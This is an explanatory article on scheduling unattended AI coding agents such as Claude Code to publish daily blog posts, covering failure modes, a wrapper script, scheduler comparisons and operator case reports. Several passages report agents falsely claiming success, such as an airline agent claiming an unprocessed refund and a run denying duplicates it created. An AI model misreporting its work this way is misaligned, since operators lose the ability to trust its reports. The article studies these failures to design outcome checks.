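# Unattended AI coding agents that publish on a schedule, and how they fail

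## How an unattended publishing run works and where it can stop

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read and edit files, run commands and respond to the results. Most people who use one sit in front of it while it works. But the same abilities let it write a blog post, save it in the right folder and send it to a website, and a timer can start it instead of a person. Some people now have an agent publish for them this way every day. An unattended run is one that a schedule or an event starts, and that nobody watches or approves while it works. A publishing pipeline is the chain of steps from the timer to a page the public can read.

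When a pipeline like this breaks, the only symptom is often a missing post, which is easy to overlook. Much of the evidence on how these failures happen comes from written accounts by people who each run a single system. Some of the rest comes from experiments on agents in general.

### The agent loop

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." On its own, a large language model (LLM) can only take in text and produce more text. A tool is an action that ordinary software carries out when the model outputs a request for it, such as opening a file, running a command or fetching a web page. The harness is the software that offers the model tools, runs them and returns the results. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a harness around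 that company's Claude models.

In each pass through the loop, the harness sends the model its instructions (the prompt), a list of tools and a record of everything so far. The model responds with text, tool calls or both. If the response contains tool calls, the harness runs them, adds the results to the record and sends the model the updated record. If it contains none, the loop ends. In Anthropic's example, a user wants some failing tests fixed. The model runs the tests on the first turn and gets three failures. It reads two files on the second turn, then edits one of them on the third and reruns the tests, which pass. On the fourth turn it writes a sentence about the fix without calling a tool, and the loop ends. The number of turns and the money spent are uncapped unless the operator sets a limit. A run that reaches either limit ends with an error and no final answer.

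The record has a maximum size, the context window, and every file and command output uses some of it up. When it is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Claude Code includes the instructions in a project file called CLAUDE.md with every request. But an instruction that appears only in the opening prompt, such as to upload the post after writing it, may be lost if the agent reads a great deal before it writes. Each new session begins with an empty conversation, so the agent can learn about yesterday's run only from files that a person or an earlier run left for it to read.

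Unlike an agent, a fixed script runs its lines in order and ends after the last one, or earlier if a line fails and the programmer told it to stop there. Scripts can also fail quietly (a badly written one continues past a failed command and still returns a success code), but anyone can read the script beforehand and find the line that uploads the file. The programmer decides in advance what counts as finished, whereas an agent's model decides this during the run. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says that in an ordinary session, Claude stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context, and the user then checks the work by hand and writes the next prompt. An unattended run has no user to check the work. The same guide recommends substitutes, including a stated condition that a second model tests each time the first one tries to stop, and plain scripts for steps that never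 vary.

The model can wrongly judge that it has finished, or that it hasn't. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) separates whether an agent has met its goal from whether it reports having done so, which most tests of agents merge. Some of its agents, which had to navigate and act in an environment, reported success after making no progress. Others reached the goal but failed to close the task. InternVL3.5-38B did this in 201 of the 399 episodes in which it had met the goal, mostly because it went on navigating. Gemini-3.1-Pro left only 4 such episodes open. We can infer little from these rates about blogs, but an agent that publishes one can make similar errors by stopping before the upload, or by continuing to work after it and publishing again.

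### Six stages of one daily post

Cwynar's *Building an Autonomous Content Pipeline* describes a working example. A timer starts an agent session at 10:00 UTC every day. The agent reads daily notes on what Cwynar has been building, picks a topic, writes 500 to 800 words, publishes them on Cwynar's site and copies the article to two blogging platforms, Dev.to and Hashnode. It then sends Cwynar the link on WhatsApp. Nobody approves any of these steps. This is one developer's account of one system, with no count of failed runs, but the order of events is typical enough for this section to follow.

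| Stage | What success means | Who or what can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The trigger fires | The command starts at the set time | The scheduler and its log |
| 2. The agent starts with the right prompt | The program runs, logs in and receives today's instructions | The script that launched it |
| 3. The agent does the work | It researches and writes what the prompt asked for | The agent; anyone who later reads the transcript |
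| 4. A complete file exists | The whole post is on disk, in the right place | Any program that opens the file |
| 5. The publishing step is accepted | The receiving server confirms that it took the post | The program that sent it |
| 6. The page is publicly visible | A stranger's browser gets the new post | Anyone with an internet connection |

On Linux and similar systems, the usual timer is cron, which runs permanently in the background. The operator gives it a line such as `0 7 * * *` followed by a command. The five fields stand for minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week, so this line runs the command at seven every morning. Cron checks its list once a minute and starts any command whose time matches. In the manual page *crontab(5)*, Vixie (2012) warns that a job scheduled in the hour skipped by the spring clock change does not run that day, and that a job scheduled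 in the hour repeated in autumn runs twice.

Under the POSIX standard, which Debian's *crontab.1p* reproduces, cron mails a job's output and errors to the operator unless the command redirects them. An operator who redirects them to a log file gets no mail. A job that never starts also triggers no mail, because it produces no output.

The agent may not start even when the command does. By default, cron looks for programs only in the folders `/usr/bin` and `/bin`, according to Debian's *crontab.5*, so it can fail to find a program that works when its owner types the name. The usual way to catch such a failure is to check the exit code, a number that every program returns when it ends; 0 conventionally means success. Anthropic says Claude Code follows this convention, so a wrapper script (the ordinary program that starts the agent, limits it, and checks and records what it did) can react to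 any other number. If the login is missing, Claude Code prints the error where the answer would have gone, and a wrapper that ignored the exit code would save that error as the article. A wrong prompt is harder to catch, because the agent starts normally even if it receives last week's instructions.

Exit codes become less informative at the third stage. When nobody is there to answer, Claude Code refuses any action that would need a person's approval and lets the run continue. The model may then try another way or report that it could not proceed, and the loop can end normally in either case. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* says the result type "success" means that Claude finished the task normally. The label describes how the loop ended, and Claude Code does not check the website before applying it. A run that ends by explaining why it couldn't upload the post may therefore have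 the same label, and the same exit code of 0, as a run that did upload it. To tell them apart, somebody would have to open the transcript, which Claude Code saves on the machine.

The finished file is the first thing a simple program can test without relying on the agent. Checking only that the file exists is a weak test, because a half-written post would pass. Checks for today's date, a minimum length and a closing paragraph are stronger, and they don't need a language model either.

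Publishing then takes one of two common routes. In one, the site is built from files kept in git, a system that records successive versions of a project. The agent or the wrapper commits the new file (records it as a new version), then runs `git push` to send that version to a server, where a separate program rebuilds the site. The other route is a publishing API, an address where a website accepts requests from programs and returns a status for each. Cwynar's pipeline uses one operation to create or update the post and another to copy it to the outside platforms. Building it included handling cases where the copy failed after the main post had gone up, and preventing a restart from running the job twice. A post can therefore be published on only some of the sites, and a repeated run can do damage unless the publishing step is idempotent, meaning that repeating it leaves the result unchanged.

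When a server accepts a push, it has only received the files. The rebuild can still fail, the site can hold the post as a draft, or a cache (a stored copy that the site serves to save time) can keep showing the old front page. An outcome check tests the result itself instead of relying on the agent's report. In this case, the check fetches the site's public address and looks for the new post.

### Missing, false and bad results

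*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) classifies failures by what goes wrong with the service, which may deliver the wrong content, deliver at the wrong time or halt. It separately classifies them by whether the system signals the failure to its users. It defines a "silent failure" as a halt in which no service arrives at all, whether or not an alarm goes off. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of one personal-assistant system, uses the term for a failure whose error signal never reaches a human in a form they can act on. Wu would therefore call a wrong answer that nobody notices a silent failure, while Avižienis et al. would call it a content failure.

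A silent non-completion is a run that does not deliver its result and gives no signal that reaches a person. Suppose the seven o'clock post fails because the agent's access key has expired. If the wrapper script detects the exit code and messages its owner at 7:01, the failure is a loud crash, which is annoying but quickly repaired. If the script writes the same error to a log that nobody reads, the run is a silent non-completion, even though the agent did exactly the same thing.

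In a false success, the agent reports that it completed a task when it did not. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated the reservation and processed the refund, while the database has no record of either. A blogging agent might similarly report that a post is live and give a broken link. As with a run that stops without reporting anything, the reader gets no post, but an operator who checks only for error messages or missing reports will not notice the false success. In AppWorld, a set of test tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping, 3,120 runs stopped partway without recording any status. Advani left them out of the analysis of false success because those agents had claimed nothing.

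A run can also complete all six stages and publish a post with bad content, such as last week's figures reported as today's or a repeat of Monday's article. An outcome check that looks only for a new page will miss this. Lateness is harder to classify because it depends on what the operator promised. A post that appears at noon instead of 7 a.m. is a timing failure if the operator promised a morning post, but not if they promised only one post a day.

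### The arithmetic of six stages

Suppose each of the six stages succeeds 99% of the time, and a failure at one has nothing to do with a failure at any other. The run needs all six, so the probabilities multiply:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.941

If each of the six stages works 99% of the time, about 94% of runs deliver a post. Over a year of daily runs, about 21 posts would be missing, although any single stage would cause fewer than four of those failures. To miss only about one post a year, every stage would have to work 99.95% of the time. One weak stage can cause more missing posts than the other five combined. If the agent did its own work properly on 90% of days and the other stages stayed at 99%, only 86% of runs would deliver a post, leaving about 53 missing a year.

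The 99% is an invented round number, and the multiplication assumes that the stages fail independently and that the first failure stops the whole run. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, lists both assumptions for models of this type. A pipeline without retries meets the second well enough, but the first is more doubtful. A single network outage can cut the agent off from its model and would also have blocked the upload, and such overlap lowers the total share of lost runs. With a 1% fault rate at each stage, that share is between 1%, if the faults always coincide, and 6%, if they never do, so 5.9% is close to the worst case.

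Failures that carry over from one day to the next do more harm. The calculation describes a blog that misses a post every two or three weeks and recovers by itself the next morning, but an expired access key stops every post until somebody replaces it. In the 22 incidents that Wu documented, the failure went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu included only failures that had gone unnoticed for a time, and the system did much besides publishing, so the range can't be used to forecast outages on a blog. But many real faults persist from run to run, and a daily blog that stopped for 60 days would lose more posts than the 99% model predicts for two years.

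## Setting up Claude Code to publish on a schedule

Suppose a blog's daily post is due at 06:00 UTC. The owner keeps notes on each day's work in a git repository. Early the next morning, cron on a small Linux server starts a wrapper script, which runs Claude Code to turn the latest notes into a post, checks that the post exists and publishes it. Finished posts go into the same repository, and a hosting service rebuilds the site whenever the main branch changes.

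### Running Claude Code without a person

Typing `claude` on the server opens an interactive session. `claude -p` instead takes a prompt on the command line, runs the agent loop, prints the final answer and exits. According to Anthropic, `claude -p` by default loads everything an interactive session in the same folder would. That includes the instructions in CLAUDE.md, hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session) and MCP servers (programs that give the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol). The hooks and servers load without warning, even in a folder the owner has never marked as trusted.

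Adding `--bare` turns all of this off, so changing a setting on the server for other work can't alter the blog's run. Anthropic recommends the flag for scripts and plans to make it the default for `-p`. An update could then break scripts that rely on today's default, because bare mode does not read CLAUDE.md unless the operator passes it explicitly. Bare mode also ignores a subscription login and needs an API key, usually in the `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` environment variable. The example uses both the flag and a key from the start.

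An operator who prefers a subscription has to leave bare mode off and can have the wrapper check the login first. According to the *CLI Reference* in claude-howto, an independent guide, `claude auth status` returns 0 if Claude Code is logged in and 1 if it isn't. A May 2026 notice in Anthropic's *Run Claude Code programmatically* said that, from 15 June, `claude -p` on a subscription would draw on a separate monthly credit. Anthropic has since removed the notice, so anyone planning a daily job on a subscription should check the current billing terms.

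A run normally prints its final answer as plain text. With `--output-format json`, Claude Code prints a record containing the answer, the session ID and the estimated cost. With `stream-json`, it writes a record for each event as the run proceeds and puts the result in the last one. The stream is the better log for an unattended job because a run that fails partway still leaves a record of what it did.

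The wrapper may also need details such as the post's title and file path. The `--json-schema` flag makes Claude Code return them in fixed fields. The schema controls only the form of the answer, so an agent can still give the path of a file it never wrote.

If an operator publishes through an MCP server and the server's configuration entry is invalid, Claude Code skips the server, carries on without the tool and exits cleanly. It prints a warning when a person runs the command in a terminal, but when a script captures the error output, the only sign is the `mcp_server_errors` field in the stream's opening record.

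### What happens when the agent asks for permission

A permission mode sets which actions Claude Code carries out without asking. In Manual mode, which the settings files call `default`, it asks before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In `acceptEdits` mode, it can write files in its working folder and run common file commands there, including `mv` and `rm`, without asking. `dontAsk` mode denies everything except read-only commands and actions the operator has allowed in advance. In `auto` mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions instead of a person.

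The operator can add rules to any of these modes. For instance, `--allowedTools "Bash(git push *)"` lets the agent run any command that starts with `git push` and a space. Without the space before the asterisk, a rule can match other commands too. In Anthropic's example, `Bash(git diff*)` would also match `git diff-index`.

Anthropic says that from version 2.1.302, a `claude -p` run with no permission mode set starts in Manual mode. If neither the mode nor a rule allows a tool call, Claude Code denies it unless the operator has arranged for something else to approve it. The run continues after a denial. Some guides say instead that the run hangs or that Claude Code approves the call, which is correct for other setups or was correct for older versions.

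| How the run starts | What happens to a request that nothing has approved |
|---|---|
| `claude -p`, no mode set, version 2.1.302 or later | Claude Code denies it and the run continues |
| The same with `--permission-prompts none` | Claude Code denies it, tells the model not to retry, and the run continues |
| `claude -p` with a program attached to answer requests | The run waits for that program |
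| `claude -p` in auto mode | The classifier allows or blocks it; repeated blocks end the run |
| Desktop scheduled task in a mode that asks | The run stalls until somebody answers |
| Cloud scheduled task | The classifier allows or blocks it; after repeated blocks the run waits for an answer |

Before version 2.1.302, some `claude -p` runs could start in auto mode, for example on another company's cloud or with telemetry turned off. Auto mode's classifier could then approve a command that the operator had never listed. Anthropic's May guide said that a run in `acceptEdits` mode "aborts" when it attempts an unlisted command, a harsher outcome than today's. According to Arantic, a third-party guide, an auto-mode run ends after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

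Cloud runs have changed too. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* described them as having no approval prompts. Anthropic now says that they normally start in auto mode and can stop to wait for a person. An operator who set up a cloud job in the summer and hasn't looked at it since may not know that it can stop.

A refused `git push` could leave the 06:00 post unpublished even though the run returns exit code 0. The operator can either allow the command or have the wrapper publish the post instead. The example uses the wrapper, so the agent only reads and writes files. The stream's final record lists any refusals under `permission_denials`, which makes them easy to search for afterwards.

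### Limits on turns, money and time

Anthropic's *CLI reference* lists two limits that work only with `-p`. `--max-turns` caps the number of passes through the loop, and `--max-budget-usd` caps spending on API calls. The costs Claude Code prints are estimates and can differ from the bill, so the budget is best treated as a guard against a runaway session. Sixty turns and three dollars are guesses for a short post, and an operator should adjust them after reading a week of logs.

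Neither limit helps if a command hangs, because a hung run takes no new turns and spends nothing. The standard Linux program `timeout` can end the run after a set time by sending SIGTERM, the normal signal for stopping a program. Anthropic says that Claude Code then kills any command still running, leaves the current turn unfinished without recording a result, and exits with code 143. The wrapper receives 124 instead, because `timeout` returns its own code after stopping a program. If the program ignores SIGTERM, `timeout` can then send SIGKILL, which no program can ignore.

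Claude Code ends a background shell command about five seconds after the agent's final answer, so an agent that starts a long upload in the background and then gives its final answer may cut off the upload. Claude Code waits up to ten minutes by default for background subagents (further agents that the first one starts), then stops them and discards their partial results.

### The wrapper script

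The script below is an illustration, not any operator's production code. It assumes a Linux account that is used only for the blog, has its own copy of the repository, and can push to the main branch without a password prompt.

```bash
#!/usr/bin/env bash
set -u

# 1. Cron has a short search path, so give the full one.
export PATH="$HOME/.local/bin:/usr/local/bin:/usr/bin:/bin"

# 2. One log per run, plus one summary line in runs.txt.
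day=$(date -u +%F)
post="posts/$day.md"
logs="$HOME/logs"; mkdir -p "$logs"
run="$logs/$(date -u +%Y%m%dT%H%M%SZ)"
finish() {
  echo "$(date -u +%FT%TZ) exit=$1 $2" >> "$logs/runs.txt"
  [ "$1" -eq 0 ] || echo "Daily post: $2" >&2
  exit "$1"
}

# 3. Allow only one run at a time.
exec 9> "$HOME/daily-post.lock"
flock -n 9 || finish 75 "another run holds the lock"

# 4. Start from the published version. Stop if today's post is there.
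cd "$HOME/blog" || finish 66 "repository missing"
timeout 2m git fetch -q origin &&
  git reset -q --hard origin/main && git clean -fdq ||
  finish 69 "could not refresh the repository"
[ -e "$post" ] && finish 0 "already published"

# 5. Load the API key and run the agent within its limits.
. "$HOME/.config/blog-agent.env"
prompt="$(cat prompts/daily.md)
Today is $day. Save the finished post as $post."
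timeout --kill-after=1m 25m claude --bare -p "$prompt" \
  --append-system-prompt-file CLAUDE.md \
  --permission-mode acceptEdits --permission-prompts none \
  --max-turns 60 --max-budget-usd 3 \
  --output-format stream-json --verbose \
  < /dev/null > "$run.jsonl" 2> "$run.err"
code=$?

# 6. Test the exit code, then test for the file itself.
[ "$code" -eq 0 ] || finish "$code" "agent failed, see $run.jsonl"
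[ -s "$post" ] || finish 65 "agent ended without a post"

# 7. Publish the post and the topic list, and nothing else.
git add "$post" state/topics.md &&
  git commit -qm "Post for $day" &&
  timeout 2m git push -q origin HEAD:main ||
  finish 74 "post written but not pushed"
finish 0 "pushed"
```

With the server's clock set to UTC, this line tells cron when to start it:

`0,30 5 * * * /home/blog/bin/daily-post.sh`

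The script runs at 05:00 and again at 05:30, which leaves time for the second attempt to finish before six if the first fails. If the first attempt publishes the post, the second finds it in step 4 and stops. The retry is safe because the file name contains the date and step 4 checks the server's copy of the repository, not a note the agent left. For example, if the first push succeeds but the network fails before the confirmation arrives, the script logs a failure at 05:20, but the 05:30 run finds the post and does not write another.

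The lock in step 3 handles a second attempt that begins while the first is still running. Linux ties the lock to the running processes, so a lock file left on disk after a crash does no harm. But a process that outlives the script would keep the lock, and later attempts would log exit code 75 until somebody killed that process.

Step 4 also throws away anything a failed run left behind, such as half a post. That makes each morning's run predictable, but it would also delete a person's unsaved edits, so the job should have its own copy of the repository.

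The script must save the agent's exit code on the line right after the agent command, because `$?` holds only the most recent command's code. If an `echo` came first, the script would record the exit code of `echo`, which is nearly always 0. Piping the agent's output through a program such as `tee`, to both display and save it, causes the same problem unless the script sets bash's `pipefail` option.

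In step 6, `-s` checks only that the post is not empty. Stronger content tests would go in the same place. Step 7 names the two files it publishes because `acceptEdits` lets the agent delete files in the folder. If the agent removed an old post by mistake, the script would leave the deletion out of the new version, and the next morning's reset would restore the file.

The `finish` function prints a line when something fails, and cron can mail that line to the operator if the server can send mail. If the server is off at the scheduled time, the script never starts, and detecting that requires a separate heartbeat monitor.

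### Six ways to schedule the job

Cron is the oldest of six ways to start Claude Code on a timer. *Run prompts on a schedule* compares three that Anthropic built into its own products. `/loop` repeats a prompt inside an open session. Desktop scheduled tasks run through the Claude app on the user's computer. Cloud scheduled tasks run on Anthropic's servers, and some menus still use their original name, routines.

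The fifth option is a GitHub Actions workflow, a file of instructions that GitHub runs and that can include a schedule. The sixth is scheduled deployments in Claude Managed Agents, a service that hosts agents on Anthropic's platform. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduced these deployments as a public beta, on 9 June 2026 according to vibecodehq (2026).

| Scheduler | Where it runs | What must stay on or valid | What a new run can see |
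|---|---|---|---|
| Cron with `claude -p` | The operator's server | The server | Files on the server; a new conversation |
| `/loop` | The operator's machine | The machine and a Claude Code session | The same conversation and local files |
| Desktop scheduled task | The operator's computer | The computer, awake, with the app open | Local files; a new conversation |
| Cloud scheduled task | Anthropic's cloud by default | The subscription and the GitHub connection | A fresh copy of the repository, and connectors |
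| Scheduled GitHub Actions | GitHub's servers by default | The workflow file on the default branch | A fresh copy of the repository, if the workflow fetches one |
| Managed Agents deployment | Anthropic's cloud or the operator's own environment | The agent and its environment | A new session with any attached files, repositories and memory stores |

The schedulers differ more in what they do when something goes wrong. The figures below come from Anthropic's current documentation where available. The limit of 100 runs an hour for cloud tasks and the 60-day rule for GitHub Actions come from *Claude Code Routines*, an independent guide.

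| Scheduler | Missed run | Overlapping runs | Quota | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cron with `claude -p` | Lost | Both run unless the script has a lock | None in cron; the API account's limits apply | None |
| `/loop` | Lost if the session is closed; one late run if it was busy | The new prompt waits for the current turn | 50 tasks per session; at most one run a minute | Seven days after creation |
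| Desktop scheduled task | One catch-up run for the last seven days | Skips the new run | Hourly through the form, or every minute by asking Claude | None |
| Cloud scheduled task | Skipped without a GitHub connection; rejected at the usage limit unless credits are on | Each run has its own session, so the prompt must guard against duplicates | Hourly per task; 100 scheduled runs an hour per account | Turns off after 72 hours without GitHub |
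| Scheduled GitHub Actions | GitHub may delay or drop it under heavy load | Both run unless the workflow forbids it | GitHub's usage limits | After 60 inactive days in a public repository |
| Managed Agents deployment | Lost | Each run has its own session | 1,000 scheduled deployments per organization | None, but some errors pause or archive it |

`/loop` is the wrong tool for a daily post because its recurring tasks expire after seven days. Anthropic now says that a task runs one last time at that point and then deletes itself, though some earlier accounts put the limit at three days. The blog would get about a week of posts and then nothing, even though nothing had malfunctioned. Closing the terminal stops the task sooner unless the user has moved the session to the background. Resuming the session restores a fixed-schedule task that hasn't expired, but doesn't make up for missed runs.

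A Desktop task lasts longer, but it can't run while the computer is asleep. Anthropic says a setting in the app can keep an idle computer awake, though closing a laptop's lid still puts it to sleep. When the computer wakes, the app makes up only the most recent run it missed. A blog that had missed six mornings would get one post, perhaps at 11 p.m., so the prompt has to say what the agent should do when a run is late. Anthropic also suggests running each new task once by hand and choosing "always allow" at each permission prompt, so that later runs don't stall there.

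When cloud tasks launched in April 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* set a limit of five runs a day on the Pro plan, 15 on Max, and 25 on Team and Enterprise. Anthropic's documentation still included a daily cap in July. The current documentation has only hourly limits, apart from the subscription's usual allowance. One post a day fits easily within any of these limits. An expired GitHub connection is a bigger risk, because the task skips its runs until the owner reconnects. If that takes more than 72 hours, the owner must also turn the task back on. A paused subscription also stops tasks until somebody restarts them.

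GitHub's 60-day rule is less likely to stop a blog that keeps its posts and workflow in one public repository, because each new post counts as activity. If the workflow is in its own public repository and publishes elsewhere, GitHub may turn off the schedule even while the blog is running normally. According to *Claude Code Routines*, when a workflow gives Claude only a plain prompt, Claude can't use the shell or GitHub's API until the operator grants those tools.

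Managed Agents gives the most detailed account of its triggers. Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments* explains that each attempt to start a session leaves a record with either the session's ID or the reason it couldn't start. A session ID shows only that the agent began work, so the operator must follow the session to learn how it ended. If too many sessions are starting at once, the service logs a failure and waits for the next scheduled time, which for a daily post is the next day. Archiving or deleting the agent ends its schedule without leaving a run record, so an operator who checked only for failed runs would miss the change. Operators can have the service notify them of such changes. They can also cap the spending on each run, but a session that reaches the cap pauses, possibly with the post half written.

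Other agents can be scheduled in the same two ways. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI have non-interactive commands, `codex exec` and `gemini -p`, that cron can start in place of `claude -p`. Each has its own permission rules and exit codes, so a wrapper needs new tests after the switch. The Codex app, Google's coding agent Jules, and the open-source personal agent OpenClaw include schedulers. General automation services such as n8n and Zapier also run jobs on a timer, but, as *Claude Code Routines* points out, the user lays out the steps in advance instead of leaving them to a model.

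### Moving the example to the cloud

An owner who doesn't want to maintain a server could run the 06:00 job as a cloud scheduled task. The schedule is a five-field cron expression in UTC. Anthropic advises against scheduling runs exactly on the hour because they can start several minutes late. For example, `7 5 * * *` would start the job at 05:07 UTC.

Claude pushes its work to a new branch whose name begins with `claude/` unless the prompt names another branch. The example's hosting service rebuilds the site only when the main branch changes, so by default the agent would write the post and push it successfully, but the post would never be published. The prompt has to tell Claude to push to main, and any protection rules on GitHub have to allow it.

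The standard cloud environment lets the agent reach package registries, the major cloud providers and common development sites, but blocks most other addresses. A request to publish through a blog's own web address would therefore fail, and the run's history could still show no error, since it records how the session ended. The owner can add the blog's address to the permitted list or use a connector, which links the Claude account to an outside service. Connectors don't need an entry on the list because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. New tasks include all of the account's connectors by default, with permission to write as well as read, so the owner should remove any the blog doesn't need.

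Moving to the cloud also removes the wrapper, the ordinary code on the server that checks for an existing post, limits the time and refuses to publish an empty file. In a cloud task, the owner has to include these steps in the prompt, and the agent may skip one. The owner can recover part of the protection by keeping a publishing script in the repository and telling the agent to run it last. The script makes the same checks every time it runs, but the agent may still fail to run it.

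### How one run learns about the last

Scheduled runs normally start with an empty conversation, except under `/loop`, so the agent may choose the same subject twice. To solve this, the example includes a file, `state/topics.md`, with one line for each post giving its date, title and subject. The prompt includes instructions to read the file before starting and add a line when finished.

The wrapper commits the list and the post together, which matters more than the file's format, because Git then pushes both or neither. If the push fails, the next run starts from the server's copy, which has neither the post nor its line in the list, so the agent can choose the subject again. If the agent kept its list elsewhere on the server, a failed push could leave an entry for a post that was never published, and the next run would skip that subject.

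Claude Code can also continue an earlier conversation, either the most recent one with `--continue` or a particular one with `--resume` and its session ID. This helps when a SIGTERM stops a run partway, because the resumed session continues the unfinished turn. It works less well as a daily memory, because the conversation grows every morning until Claude Code has to summarize it, and an error from Monday stays in the record that the model reads on Friday. A short file is easier for a person to read and correct.

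A job that moves to the cloud loses access to anything stored only on the owner's computer. Each run starts with a new copy of the repository on a different machine, without the owner's local notes, unpushed drafts or MCP servers added on the command line. A prompt such as "use yesterday's notes" may work in testing on a laptop but fail in the cloud because the notes aren't there. Anything the agent needs has to be in the repository, in the prompt or reachable through a connector or the network.

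In a cloud run, Claude starts from the repository's default branch, normally main. If Monday's run pushes its post and updated topic list to a `claude/` branch and nobody merges it into main, Tuesday's run will read Sunday's list. It could then choose Monday's subject again, even though Monday's run recorded it correctly.

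## Runs that never start or stop before publishing

A topic list, a lock and a file check protect the blog only if the wrapper script runs far enough to use them, and on some days it doesn't. Most operators who describe these failures wrote about them after the fix, and few counted their successful runs.

### Two jobs that failed before Claude could work

In *The Alarm Clock Was Broken*, Idapixl describes a script that was supposed to start a Claude session every few hours, commit the results to git and push them to GitHub. It failed for six days before anyone noticed. The command that started Claude used a `--cwd` flag to set the working folder. Claude Code has no such flag, so the command returned exit code 1 before a session began. The script didn't need the flag, because it had already moved to the right folder.

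Anyone who typed that command at a terminal would have seen an error at once, but Windows Task Scheduler ran the script inside headless-tty, a program that gives a job an imitation terminal. The error went to the imitation terminal, which saved nothing to a file, and Idapixl had set up no alerts. Idapixl first tried to diagnose the problem by running the script through headless-tty, which again hid the error. Seeing no output and no errors, Idapixl concluded that the script probably worked.

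Finding the faults took three more rounds of testing. In the second round, Idapixl copied the output to a log file and found that the script was stopping at `$USER`, a variable that Linux sets and Git Bash on Windows does not. In the third, the script reached Claude and worked until Idapixl put `--cwd` back to match the original. In the fourth, Idapixl found that the counter of the day's sessions had stayed at 0. The script allowed 12 sessions a day and updated the counter only after a session, so 0 out of 12 looked like a healthy budget even though nothing had run. Idapixl had tested the budget check, the git synchronization and the timeout, but never the exact command that started Claude.

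The repaired version writes a log, posts each session's outcome to the chat service Discord, and had been running on a Linux server for weeks when Idapixl wrote the account. Idapixl also says seven sessions in a row repeated the same service check because the script had failed to save a timestamp. If every automated run failed before Claude started, those sessions must have begun some other way, perhaps by hand or after the first repair. Idapixl doesn't explain this discrepancy or say what eventually led someone to investigate.

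Even a complete log doesn't help if nobody reads it. In *Day 28｜交給 Claude 每天自動跑，怎麼確認它真的做完？*, Marcus (2026) describes another Windows machine, where Task Scheduler ran `claude -p` every morning to check the health of a software project. Marcus believed the job was in daily use, but eventually read the logs and found that every run for about three weeks from 11 July had ended with exit code 1.

The cause was a mismatch in text formats. Marcus had saved the script in UTF-8, the usual format today, without the optional marker at the start of the file that identifies it, so Windows PowerShell 5.1 read the script as Big5, an older format for traditional Chinese. The Chinese instructions turned to gibberish, and Claude in effect received an empty prompt. Both formats store plain English letters the same way, so a test with an English prompt would probably have passed.

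Marcus's job at least returned an error, whereas the example wrapper for the 06:00 blog could lead Claude to write a post on any subject. The wrapper adds a line with the date and file name to the contents of the prompt file, so Claude would still receive an instruction to save a post if that file were missing. The wrapper should check that the prompt file exists and isn't empty before it starts Claude.

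### When the scheduler loses or repeats a run

In those two cases the timer worked and the command failed. Users have also reported faults in the scheduling itself. Aident AI's *Claude Code Scheduled Task Didn't Run?*, a guide from a company that sells tools for connecting agents to other services, summarizes public issue reports about Claude Code from 28 to 30 July 2026. They describe four symptoms:

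- a task's last-run time moved forward, although there was no session and no output;
- tasks that should have run once never started;
- the scheduler recorded tasks as successful after something interrupted them during a tool call;
- some scheduled slots fired more than once.

Anthropic had not confirmed a cause when Aident AI published the guide, and the guide lists no verified fix. The reports also don't give a failure rate. Calculating one would require the number of scheduled runs that worked, and people rarely file issues about those.

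There is firmer evidence that a scheduler can record an interrupted run as a success. Marcus set up a Desktop scheduled task that was due to run every minute, look for undelivered notifications and open a ticket for each one. He then compared the app's history with the records of the server that received the tickets. The history marked all 13 runs as successful, including one that Marcus had stopped partway, one that reported checking nothing, and four that a hook had blocked before Claude did anything. This was one task on one computer, but the server's records support his report.

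AgentKit Works' *Why does my scheduled AI agent report success but do nothing?* describes similar failures. The company, which sells instruction files for agents, says three of its own jobs showed a green status for days while writing nothing. Two of its tasks also recorded the time they were due instead of the time they ran, six and twelve hours later. This kind of error can make a last-run time misleading, though nobody has shown that it caused the July reports.

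A run that is waiting for permission can block the runs after it. When Marcus first ran the Desktop task by hand, it stopped at a permission prompt with three choices: refuse, allow once, or allow and switch to auto mode for that run. Anthropic advises choosing "always allow", but the prompt didn't offer that option. When Marcus allowed one command, the run stalled again at the next. While it was stalled, the app didn't start the runs that came due or list them in its history. The stalls ended when Marcus set the task itself to auto mode. If a daily task behaves the same way, one unanswered prompt on Monday could keep the blog from publishing any posts until somebody opens the app.

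The opposite fault, a scheduled run that starts twice, also occurs outside Claude Code. In *Scheduled automation ran twice*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reports that an automation set for 7 a.m. ran at 6 and again at 7, and another set for 8 ran at 7 and 8. The one-hour gap suggests a time-zone error, but the report doesn't establish one.

A lock can't prevent all the damage from repeated runs. The Desktop app correctly did not start a new run while an old one was still going, but Marcus's two undelivered notifications still produced 12 tickets, because each run began with an empty conversation and opened its tickets again. In a separate test with `claude -p`, Marcus started a second run 30 seconds after the first, and the two opened four tickets between them. The second run reported that there were no duplicates. The total fell to the correct two when he put a lock around the job, or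 when he used a ticket system that rejected repeats of the same order and problem. Marcus tried each arrangement only once. The results support using both protections on a blog, as the example wrapper does.

Anthropic confirmed in *Claude Desktop app unresponsive* (2026) that a scheduler fault sent the app into an infinite loop on 8 March for people who had scheduled tasks and whose clocks had gone forward overnight. The app got stuck trying to place tasks in the hour that the clocks had skipped. To get it working again, users could install an update or temporarily switch the computer to a time zone without daylight saving time. Cron would have missed only the jobs due in that hour, but the frozen app couldn't start any tasks until its owner stepped in.

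### Runs that stop before the push

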